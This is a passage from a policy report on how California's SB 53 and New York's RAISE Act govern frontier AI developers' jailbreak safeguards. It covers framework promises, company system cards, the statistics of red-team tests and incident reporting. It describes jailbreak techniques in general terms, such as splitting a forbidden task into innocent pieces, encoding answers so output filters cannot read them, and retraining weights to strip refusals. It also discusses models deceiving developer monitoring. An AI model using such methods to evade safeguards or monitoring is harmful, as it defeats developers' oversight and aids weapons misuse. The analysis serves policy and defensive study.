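| About 1 April 2027, then every three months | Send Cal OES, the governor's emergency services office, summaries of any internal-use assessments, unless Quillon has notified it of another reasonable schedule | Send the summaries to DIGIT, unless DIGIT has agreed to another schedule |
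| By January 2028, then every year | Review the framework | Same |
| By January 2029 | Nothing further | Renew the disclosure statement, if no change has required it sooner |
| Within 30 days of materially changing the framework | Publish the new version and the reasons | Same |
| After a critical safety incident | Report to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it | Report to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of having enough facts for a reasonable belief |

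If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Quillon must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In practice, Quillon will probably report to both states within New York's 72-hour deadline, because it will have little reason to withhold from California a report it has already sent to New York.

An update to the chatbot in June 2027 would require a new transparency report if the new version is "substantially modified". Quillon's framework must explain how the company decides this. Quillon could write criteria that cover a new round of training but not a change to the filters around the model, even one that makes jailbreaks much easier.

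Most of these duties would not apply if Quillon's numbers were slightly different. If its revenue in 2026 had been $450 million, it would not need a framework, risk summaries or a New York disclosure statement in 2027. If it had trained the same chatbot with 9 × 10^25 operations, it would have none of the duties in the table, whatever its revenue, unless it also had a larger model.

Suppose that in February 2027 outside testers find a low-effort universal jailbreak that gets the model to help with biological weapons. The calendar includes no deadline for fixing it. If Quillon promised in its framework to hold back a model until it has fixed such a problem, it must delay the release. If it promised only to review whether the safeguards are adequate, it can hold the review, decide that they are and release the model on 15 March, as long as it summarises its risk assessments and their results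 and does not mislead anyone about them.

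## Writing safeguard commitments, and judging how much they commit to

Like Quillon, every large developer that writes a framework must choose between promising to hold back a model with a known universal jailbreak and promising only to review the problem.

### What a framework must describe

Five of the ten required topics directly concern misuse safeguards. The wording is almost identical in the California Legislature's text and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the Senate's copy of the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act.

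| Topic | What the developer must describe | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | How it defines and tests for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | How dangerous a model must be to cross a threshold, and which tests count |
| Mitigations | How it applies them, based on the results of those tests | Which safeguards to use, and how hard they must be to break |
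| Review | How it reviews whether mitigations are adequate when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company | What "adequate" means, and whether a bad review stops the release |
| Outside assessors | How it uses third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of mitigations | Who they are, how long they get and what they can see |
| Internal governance | How it makes sure that staff carry out these processes | Who has the final say |

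The other topics are industry standards, updates to the framework, the security of unreleased model weights, critical safety incidents, and risks from using models internally.

A developer applies mitigations based on its capability test results, so a model that stays below the company's own threshold may need no special safeguards. A high threshold can therefore weaken a framework even if its listed safeguards are excellent. To comply on outside testing, a developer could probably write that it decides case by case whether to use outside assessors.

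A developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices, and this requirement may become more important. If a standards body adopted a test of jailbreak resistance, every large developer would have to address it in its framework, although a developer could probably write that it uses a different test.

California has not decided how detailed a framework must be. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count this among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

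### One promise written three ways

Suppose Quillon is drafting its promise about biological weapons. It could write something vague:

> Quillon applies robust safeguards, appropriate to the level of risk, so that its models do not help anyone make biological weapons.

It could promise a procedure:

> Before releasing a frontier model, Quillon pays two outside teams to spend 60 hours each looking for universal jailbreaks in biology. Its safety committee reads their reports before the chief executive decides whether to release the model.

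Or it could promise a measurable level:

> Quillon releases a frontier model only if two outside teams, with the same access as a paying customer, have each spent 60 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in biology and found none. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets correct answers to more than 75 of the 100 questions in Quillon's test set.

Whether Quillon has broken its promise depends on the version it chose.

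| What happens | Vague promise | Procedure | Measurable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team finds a universal jailbreak after 20 hours. The committee reads the report, and Quillon releases the model anyway. | Probably no breach | No breach | Breach |
| Quillon gives each team only 40 hours. They find nothing. | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| Both teams spend 60 hours and find nothing. A stranger finds a universal jailbreak a month after the release. | Probably no breach | No breach | No breach |
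| The model passes every test. A week after the release, Quillon turns off its output filters to save money. | Possible breach | No breach | No breach |

To enforce the vague promise, the state would have to persuade a court that Quillon's safeguards were not "robust" or "appropriate", and Quillon could hire experts to argue that they were. The procedure is much easier to enforce, because invoices and meeting minutes would show whether the teams got their 60 hours and whether the committee read the reports.

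Only the measurable promise makes the release depend on the test result. But Quillon still controls the test. If it chose 100 questions so hard that the model could answer only 70 of them without safeguards, no jailbreak could count as universal.

The last row of the table shows an advantage of the vague language, which covers the whole life of the model, while the two precise promises cover only the period before release. A careful drafter would add a promise to keep the tested safeguards running and to retest the model if Quillon changes them.

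A vague promise can also cause legal trouble even if the developer keeps it. A developer whose framework lacks the detail New York requires may already be violating the law. And if Quillon knew that an expert could break its safeguards in 10 minutes, calling them robust could be a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

Even so, the duty to follow the framework gives companies a reason to be vague. Quillon could break the law by failing to meet any number it includes, so a cautious lawyer would probably remove most of them.

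### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two documents, one written for regulators and one that they follow voluntarily. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced that its Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its framework under the law, while its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) explained that it wrote the new document to meet its legal obligations and still treats its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

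The division matters because the duty to comply applies to the framework a company publishes under the law. Anthropic would probably not violate that duty by breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy. But it could still violate the ban on misleading statements, which covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

A compliance document can cover more risks than a voluntary one. Anthropic's compliance framework covers hacking and all four kinds of weapon named in the laws, according to the company's transparency page (Anthropic, 2026). Its voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for hacking. However, the voluntary policy describes Anthropic's planned safeguards against those weapons in some detail.

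Both companies' triggers for safeguards focus on the point at which a model could help a beginner. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets its first threshold at models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. A second threshold applies to models that could replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

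OpenAI's framework has three tiers. A model reaches the second if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the third if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making a biological agent without human help.

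The date in OpenAI's second tier sets a fixed baseline. If the company instead compared each model with whatever was already on the market, it could argue that every new model added only a little help, even as the total became very dangerous. For new weapons, Anthropic similarly compares its models with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

OpenAI's framework also covers more hacking than the laws require, because it includes the risk that a model makes large cyberattacks much easier for criminals, without the statutory condition that no human is meaningfully supervising the model. It is unclear whether a state could enforce that part, because both laws define a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and that definition includes the condition. OpenAI promises less for nuclear and radiological weapons. It says it builds safeguards mainly against biological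 and chemical threats, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings.

**What counts as sufficient.** Anthropic promises to keep filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the first version of a system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. It also promises access controls, attack testing, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and threat monitoring. The filter promise sets a real minimum, but only Anthropic can easily check it, because an outsider would need the old filters to compare with the new ones. It is also unclear whether the filters must be as robust against current attacks or only against the old ones. Attackers have better tools than when Anthropic introduced the filters, so a system that performs equally well against the old attacks may now be broken much sooner.

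Anthropic also recommends a more demanding test for the whole industry. Under this test, a developer should make a strong argument that its models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That argument should include a strong case that jailbreaks cannot reliably get around its safeguards for long. Anthropic expects to meet this test itself, but writes that it "cannot make guarantees" because attackers keep adapting.

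OpenAI's test is whether the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels" after it has applied appropriate mitigations and allowed a margin of safety. If the risk is higher, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has done more. It also promises to write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that conclusion wrong. Its tiers describe what a model can do but do not list the safeguards each tier requires.

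OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model with unacceptable risk goes beyond what California or New York requires. The wording probably draws on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, since OpenAI's framework also serves as a public summary for that code. According to two 2025 worksheets from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute that quote the code, companies that sign it agree to use mitigations that keep risks acceptable (*Indicator Risk Treatment*) and to base release decisions on whether the risks are acceptable (*Indicator Risk Governance*). By putting this promise in its Californian framework, OpenAI has made it enforceable under state law. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, so the state would struggle to prove a breach unless the company's own records showed that it thought the risk was too high.

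Neither company's test includes a number of hours, a cost or a success rate that an attacker must not beat.

**Who decides.** At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's periodic Risk Reports and decide whether its safeguards and plans are adequate. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must also approve the report. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can override it. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) want OpenAI to remove that power.

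How much a safeguard commitment binds a developer depends partly on its escape clauses. Anthropic can change the details of its safeguards as long as they remain at least as strong. When it describes a mitigation in a Risk Report, it promises either to keep to the description or to track and report noteworthy deviations. Much of OpenAI's flexibility comes from qualifiers such as "appropriate" and, for outside experts' recommendations, "as available and appropriate".

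A larger exception depends on what competitors do. Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), explains that a footnote in the previous policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of capability without equivalent ones. The current policy puts this condition in the main text. Anthropic commits to keeping its existing protections whatever other companies do. It treats most of the stronger measures as recommendations, which it will follow if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

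Williams and Freund worried about this change at first, especially because Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. They came to think that honesty about the limits was better than a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that the old approach gave the company a reason to conclude that its model hadn't crossed a threshold when crossing it would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a serious problem for any framework in which the same company makes the promise and decides when it applies.

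### How reviewers grade the frameworks

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies as of December 2025. By then, twenty companies had agreed to publish one under commitments that began at a 2024 summit in Seoul. METR compares the policies without scoring them.

The Future of Life Institute does give grades. Its 2026 index covers nine companies in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. The criteria for that area come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of frameworks. They ask:

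- how thoroughly the company identifies risks
- whether it turns them into measurable thresholds that trigger a response
- whether its mitigations are comprehensive, including its safeguards for released models
- whether it has clear responsibility for risk and independent oversight

Reviewers from a panel of seven outside experts graded each company from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades. The reviewers could weight the four criteria as they liked and gave one grade for the whole area, so the index has no separate score for misuse safeguards.

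| Company | Grade for framework | Main criticisms in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | Thresholds are qualitative; the company retreated from its commitment to pause |
| OpenAI | C+ | Thresholds are hard to measure and outsiders cannot enforce them; leaders can override the safety group |
| Google DeepMind | C | It is unclear who can stop a release independently of the company's executives |
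| Meta | C− | Thresholds are hard to measure; nobody audits compliance |
| xAI | D | No procedure connects crossing a threshold with the decision to release a model |

The criticism of xAI is the most serious for misuse safeguards. The reviewers considered xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding because the company had not committed to do anything when a model crosses one. A company that makes no such commitment can set sensible thresholds, test for them carefully, and still release a model that crosses them without breaking its framework.

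Google DeepMind had recently expanded its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company. Meta had added detail on how it identifies risks and how people might misuse its models. These additions show more of the dangers the companies consider, but they do not specify what level of protection is enough or who can block a release. The reviewers asked both companies for measurable thresholds tied to levels of risk.

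Publishing a framework did not by itself raise a company's grade much. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published one, yet each received a D−, just below xAI. The institute attributes their grades largely to Chinese regulation. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which also had no full framework, each received an F.

The grades are based mostly on public documents and a survey that xAI did not return, and the institute had to assume that what companies reported was true. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the reviewers could not have seen Anthropic's July revision. Experts who dislike a company's retreat from a pause may give its framework a lower grade even if its safeguards against jailbreaks have not changed.

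Some evidence suggests that the grades track real differences in protection, though they are a poor substitute for testing the models with attacks. FAR.AI's attacks in July failed against the models from Anthropic and OpenAI but broke Google's cheaply and xAI's even more cheaply, and the companies' framework grades follow much the same order. But four companies are too few to establish a pattern, and a company that spends heavily on safety probably produces both better safeguards and a better document.

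### Redacting a framework

The grounds for redacting a transparency report also apply to a framework, and some safeguard details clearly meet them. If Quillon published the exact rules its filters use to flag questions about viruses, attackers could word their questions to avoid them. Quillon would find it harder to justify redacting the promise that two teams will spend 60 hours looking for a jailbreak, because an attacker gains little from knowing that.

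The developer makes this judgment itself, and no official has to approve it in advance. The developer must keep the full text, but neither law requires it to send that text to the state. New York's DIGIT could require this by regulation, since the act lists "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office" among the extra requirements DIGIT may consider.

A redacted promise is probably still binding because it remains part of the framework. But members of the public cannot tell whether a company has broken a promise they cannot read, so enforcement would depend on employees or on investigators who obtain the full text.

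Anthropic's voluntary policy includes an outside check on redactions, though only for its Risk Reports. An independent reviewer reads a nearly unredacted version and comments publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable. Anthropic must arrange this review only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that could largely automate or dramatically speed up AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it.

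### Changing a framework

A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Neither law defines "material", sets a standard for the justification or requires anyone outside the company to approve the change. The change can also weaken the framework.

Suppose Quillon has made the measurable promise, and one of the outside teams finds a universal jailbreak after 20 hours. On 14 March 2027, Quillon reduces the required testing time from 60 hours to 10. The model now passes, and Quillon releases it the next day. It has until 13 April to publish the change and the reasons for it.

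It is uncertain whether Quillon could lawfully rely on the new version before publishing it. The laws require a developer to publish its framework and comply with it, so a court might hold Quillon to the 60-hour version until it published the new one. Quillon's transparency report would also be due by the day of the release, and the company could hardly describe the 10-hour test honestly in that report without revealing the change. Publishing the new version on 14 March would remove most of this legal doubt, and Quillon could still release the model on 15 March.

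Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter about timing, requiring the company to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect. The board must also approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In its announcement about SB 53, Anthropic correctly argued that the law stops companies from abandoning commitments "quietly", though they can still abandon them openly.

Anthropic's change log shows how brief a justification can be. The company issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In May, it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, explaining that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). Such a change to a company's statutory framework would surely be material, because it would alter what triggers the company's safeguards. The law does not make clear whether a one-line explanation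 would be enough.

In an older entry in the same log, from October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It said the extra time had produced better tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. If the deadline had been in a framework under SB 53, the delay could have been a violation, but the company could still have changed the deadline for the next round.

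## Reporting safeguard tests when a model is released

Quillon can weaken its framework just before a release, but both states still require it to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How little must concern safeguards

SB 53 lists eleven items to report when a model is released. Seven are basic facts that every frontier developer must give, such as the release date and the languages the model supports. Of these seven, only the statement of any general restrictions on use is close to a disclosure about safeguards, and a developer could probably satisfy it by repeating its terms of service.

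The other four items apply only to large developers, which must summarise their risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outsiders, and other steps taken under the framework. None mentions safeguards. A jailbreak test belongs in the report if the developer's framework makes it part of assessing catastrophic risk or requires it as a separate step. If a developer doesn't commit to jailbreak tests in its framework, it may have none to summarise.

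Suppose Quillon chose the vague version of its promise, to apply robust safeguards appropriate to the risk. Its whole account of misuse might read:

> Quillon assessed the model for catastrophic risk from biological weapons and cyberattacks, as its framework requires, and found the risk acceptable. Two outside firms took part in the assessment. Quillon applied safeguards appropriate to the risk.

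This mentions all four items but doesn't give the hours of testing, the number of attacks or the success rate. A court might expect more from a "summary", but the law doesn't specify how much more. If Quillon had made the measurable promise instead, it would also have to report that two teams each spent 60 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, because its framework would require that step. If one team had found a jailbreak after 20 hours, Quillon would risk making a misleading statement if it called the risk acceptable without disclosing the jailbreak.

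California encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these reports. SB 53 also does not require a developer to update the report if someone breaks the safeguards a week later. OpenAI did revise its card for GPT-6 Astra on three dates in September, correcting some health scores and adding appendices on other products, so the card's contents depend on the version.

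### Three reports from the second half of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI publish far more than the minimum. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter safeguards for the public and looser ones for vetted users. Its account of safeguard testing is unusually specific but covers only hacking.

Three outside firms attacked Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to make the model reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete, working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 "dual-use" ones, which have both legitimate and harmful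 uses. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

Trajectory Labs also reported 11 possible breaks, which Anthropic reviewed. In one, the model had found and patched a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that looked defensive or educational, and never showed the model the target or the overall aim. Six of those ten sessions produced no working attack. The other four did, with a second, less capable model supplying the critical steps.

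Anthropic does not treat these four as serious failures, because it expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. That may be right, but the card reports no test of it. A patient attacker would also split a task into innocent pieces. If Anthropic had written only that its testers found no universal jailbreak, outsiders could not have known that this method sometimes worked.

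Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, but this headline finding is narrower than it sounds. The term comes from a draft scale that Anthropic published when it redeployed Fable 5. The scale rates jailbreaks by how far they extend an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how much effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is severe on all four criteria, so a universal jailbreak that only an expert could find might get a lower rating.

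The card has much less on biological safeguards, although biological weapons are among the clearest catastrophic risks in both laws. Experts tested what the model could do with its safeguards removed. Anthropic lists its protections and concludes that they make the risk low but "still not negligible". The card has no section on how well the biological filters resist attack. Without production filters, the model handled long conversations about biological weapons worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic writes that its layered safeguards help offset this, but its charts for those conversations don't show the model with the filters on.

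It is also hard to tell how close the model came to needing stronger protection. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic treats the model as having crossed the first of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. For the second, Anthropic relied on a broader judgement that the model cannot yet replace rare specialists. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next version's card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with a similar decision about that model but wanted to know what kind of higher number would have changed it.

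OpenAI's jailbreak section for GPT-6 Astra, published two days after Anthropic's card, describes a different kind of testing, in which OpenAI attacked the main model without the classifiers that protect it in production. One test used a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and hacking, which other AI models had written to break earlier versions of GPT. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to check that the model had not just learned to resist familiar attacks. The other test used attackers that changed their approach in response to the model's answers. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on both tests. In a separate post, OpenAI puts Astra's refusal rate on hacking jailbreaks at 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

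An outside tester's account can add details that a developer is free to omit. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives dates and describes a failure, though it is not a transparency report, since SecureBio did not develop the model. SecureBio received access on 26 October and sent its first findings four days later. With the classifiers off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

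Every version with full production safeguards refused throughout. A tester with access only to the finished product would therefore have missed that one layer was barely working. SB 53 would probably allow a developer to omit such an episode from its report.

| | Anthropic on Fable 5.1 | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test effort | 74 hours and over 6,500 requests by one firm; over 6,700 prompts by another; automated attacks | A fixed set of attack prompts; adaptive attackers given increasing numbers of attempts | 18 days from first access to final report |
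| Who tested | Anthropic, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs, Gray Swan | OpenAI, SecureBio and four private firms | SecureBio |
| Success rates | Gray Swan's attacker: 0 of 100 harmful questions, 2 of 100 dual-use | SecureBio: the protected model refused 82.9% of requests it should refuse | Early version without classifiers rarely refused; updated version always did |
| Universal jailbreaks | Trajectory Labs found none | The four firms found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria; OpenAI thinks some probably exist | The refusal test does not look for them |
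| What the developer fixed | No fix described for the 11 possible breaks | Added defences against hacking jailbreaks from its own searches | Restored refusals in the underlying model |
| What the tests leave out | Attacks on the biological filters | Production classifiers, in the main jailbreak tests | Hacking |

### What zero successes can prove

Several of these results are at or near zero. How much a zero proves depends on how many attempts the tester made and how the tester chose them.

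Suppose a tester draws 300 attack prompts at random from a large pool, and none succeeds against the model. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^300. If *p* were 1%, that would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1%.

If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which for small *p* gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, and −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. The limit is about 3% after 100 attempts without a success, and about 0.1% after 3,000.

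For Gray Swan's 100 harmful questions, the rule gives a limit of about 3% on the share of such questions where this particular attacker would succeed. This assumes the 100 were a fair sample of what people might ask.

The same calculation cannot show that the failure rate in Trajectory Labs' test was below 0.05%, because its 6,500 requests were not independent. Testers working on a task build each request on the answers to earlier ones, so thousands of requests may amount to only a few dozen real attempts. The four assisted attacks may also count as successes, in which case the number of successes was not zero.

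Even if a valid test puts the attack success rate at no more than 1%, the safeguard offers little protection against someone who can keep trying, and real attackers also adapt. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the average success rate across the pool of prompts the tester sampled from. Attackers have no reason to draw from that pool, because they need only one prompt that works.

Imagine that Quillon's filter fails whenever a request is disguised in a certain way, and that only one prompt in 100,000 in the tester's pool uses that disguise. A test of 300 random prompts would miss the weakness 99.7% of the time, and a test of 3,000 would still miss it 97% of the time. Quillon could truthfully report a failure rate below 1%, but an attacker who discovers the disguise could use it on every request and succeed almost every time.

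Attackers can also learn from refusals. Anthropic tries to capture this in an internal test with an automated attacker that can call the model 400 times, see which requests the safeguards block, and return to an earlier point to try another route. Those 400 calls make up one search, so they count as a single attempt for the rule of three. The search is still a much better guide to what a determined person could do than 400 unrelated prompts would be.

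Figures about known attacks need the same caution. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned in July, after a jailbreak had prompted US export controls, its new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence that Anthropic had dealt with that technique, but it doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find a different one.

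### Why companies' figures are hard to compare

OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate comes from tests that focus on the model's own refusals, while Gray Swan's two successes in 200 came from attacking Anthropic's model with its filters on. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's model is safer.

In one report, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to Anthropic's standard set of harmful requests 94.67% of the time with no instructions from the company, and 99.53% of the time with the instructions used in Anthropic's own chat service. The same underlying model failed about eleven times as often without the instructions. Neither figure includes the effect of the production filters.

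The scoring rule can greatly change a model's reported result. In OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers, the model passes at a given number of attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model that resists 99% of individual attempts would score 99% if each attempt were scored separately, but only about 37% if it had to resist 100 in a row, assuming the attempts are independent.

Companies also disagree about what a safeguard should block. Gray Swan got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws in code and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic did not count this as a failure because its policy now allows it. A company with a stricter policy might count the same answers as successful jailbreaks, so loosening a policy can improve a safety score even if the model's answers stay the same.

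Someone also has to decide whether an answer is harmful enough to count. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian study that collected 702 harmful answers from Fable 5, three AI models judged each apparent success by majority vote. Anthropic itself reviewed Trajectory Labs' possible breaks. These judgements can be disputed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch in June, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

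Comparing a company's new model with its old one is more reliable, but only within the same report. Anthropic changed its automated hacking test for Fable 5.1, removing two tasks, adding seven and upgrading the model that checks for cheating. It then reran the test on earlier models so that the comparison would be fair, which means the scores it published before are out of date. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores across its system cards for similar reasons. It also says it chose its fixed prompts because they were designed to break earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. Some of Astra's apparent improvement may come from that choice.

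To compare companies' safeguards fairly, a single tester has to run the same attacks on all their models and score the results the same way, as FAR.AI and Gray Swan do. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires such testing.

Where a company places a bad result also affects what readers learn. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, criticised Anthropic's June card for giving several declines in safety little prominence under a reassuring headline. It found a similar pattern in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's September card does better, because Anthropic acknowledges in the opening summary that the new model gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent models did.

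### The case for publishing less

Anthropic explains some of the gaps in its card by saying that the card covers what is new about a model, while a regularly published Risk Report examines the safeguards for all its models in depth. If a model has crossed a threshold but the right protections are already in place, Anthropic may spend less time discussing the threshold. For models that do not advance the state of the art, it may skip expensive studies that are unlikely to change its conclusions.

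The card avoids repetition by relying on the Risk Report, and Fable 5.1 uses the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. But the report describes Anthropic's models as of 15 July, about seven weeks before Fable 5.1 came out, so it doesn't show how the old filters perform with the new model.

Security is a stronger reason to withhold some details. As with a framework, it is a good reason to withhold working prompts and the inner design of filters, but a much weaker one for withholding the hours spent testing, the number of attempts or the success rates. Anthropic's account of Trajectory Labs' work, for example, gives the effort, the results and even the general method of attack without printing the prompts.

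If a developer such as Quillon blacks out a sentence in its transparency report, it must explain the redaction. But the laws require only summaries, so Quillon can leave the sentence out instead. Unless the omission makes the report misleading, Quillon does not have to justify it or disclose that anything is missing.

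## Deciding whether a jailbreak is a reportable critical safety incident

A transparency report describes a model on the day of its release. If someone breaks the model's safeguards later, the developer must report it to the state only if it is a "critical safety incident". A jailbreak by itself almost certainly isn't one, because the definition requires either actual harm or deception by the model itself.

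### Four kinds of incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. New York's current RAISE Act, which the law firm Wiley outlines in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, uses the same list.

| Event | Harm required | Why a jailbreak alone falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft | Death or bodily injury | A jailbreak works through the model's ordinary inputs and leaves the weights alone |
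| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Yes, but the laws don't say how much | Nothing has happened yet except that the model gave a forbidden answer |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Nobody has been hurt, and the model is usually doing what its user wants |
| A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | None | The user normally does the deceiving, and the model is the one deceived |

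One unusual case comes closer to being reportable. Suppose a developer releases a model's weights under a licence that forbids users to remove its refusals, and somebody retrains the model to remove them. That might count as an unauthorised modification of the weights, which would be reportable if it led to even one injury.

The other case involves deception, where a jailbreak gets a model to write its answer in a code that the output filter can't read. The model is then helping to deceive the developer's monitoring, and the law does not require the deception to be the model's own idea. A developer would reply that the definition describes a model working against its developer, and that this model was only following a user's instructions. The developer probably has the better argument. The definition also excludes deception that comes up in a test designed to provoke it.

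### How much harm misuse must cause

Ordinary misuse can qualify as a critical safety incident only if it results in harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It is unclear whether that harm must reach the catastrophic threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Suppose a terrorist uses a jailbroken model to make a nerve agent and releases the agent in a crowded station. The attack could have killed hundreds, but the agent spreads poorly and seriously injures 12 people.

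On a strict reading, the developer has nothing to report, because a catastrophic risk materialises only if a disaster of a certain size happens. Two other parts of the definition of a critical safety incident set a lower threshold, "death or bodily injury", which suggests that legislators chose not to use it here.

On a broader reading, the attack is reportable because it created a real risk of mass casualties and some of the harm occurred, and the legislators wrote "harm" without giving an amount. This reading suits the law's purpose better. According to the act's findings, reporting should keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", and a California State Assembly analysis describes the system as a way to track "severe or high-risk events". Under the strict reading, the state will usually learn about a reportable weapons attack from the news before the developer reports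 it.

The strict reading still fits the words more closely, and a developer that would rather not report can rely on it.

### A test applied to five cases

A developer could work through the definition in this order:

1. Did the event involve one of the developer's frontier models?
2. Has anyone suffered harm? If not, the event is reportable only if the model deceived the developer.
3. Did tampering with the weights or a loss of control cause death or injury? If so, the developer must report it.
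4. If not, did the model give expert-level help with a listed weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control?
5. Did the model materially contribute to the harm, with more than information already public elsewhere?
6. Did that single event kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage? On the strict reading, the answer must be yes.

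All five cases below involve frontier models.

**A researcher finds a universal jailbreak.** It gets a model to answer almost any question about biological weapons, and the researcher tells only the developer. The test ends at the second question because nobody has suffered harm and the model has not deceived its developer. The developer doesn't have to report the jailbreak to the state, no matter how good the model's answers are or how long the jailbreak keeps working.

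**A jailbroken model helps with ransomware that costs $40 million.** If criminals chose the victims and ran the attack themselves, the incident fails the fourth question because they were supervising the model. If an agent had done everything alone, the type of attack would qualify, but the cost would be only 4% of the $1 billion threshold. If the ransomware shut down a hospital and a patient died, someone could argue that the developer had lost control of its model. But the criminals had control of it, so this probably isn't what legislators meant by loss of control.

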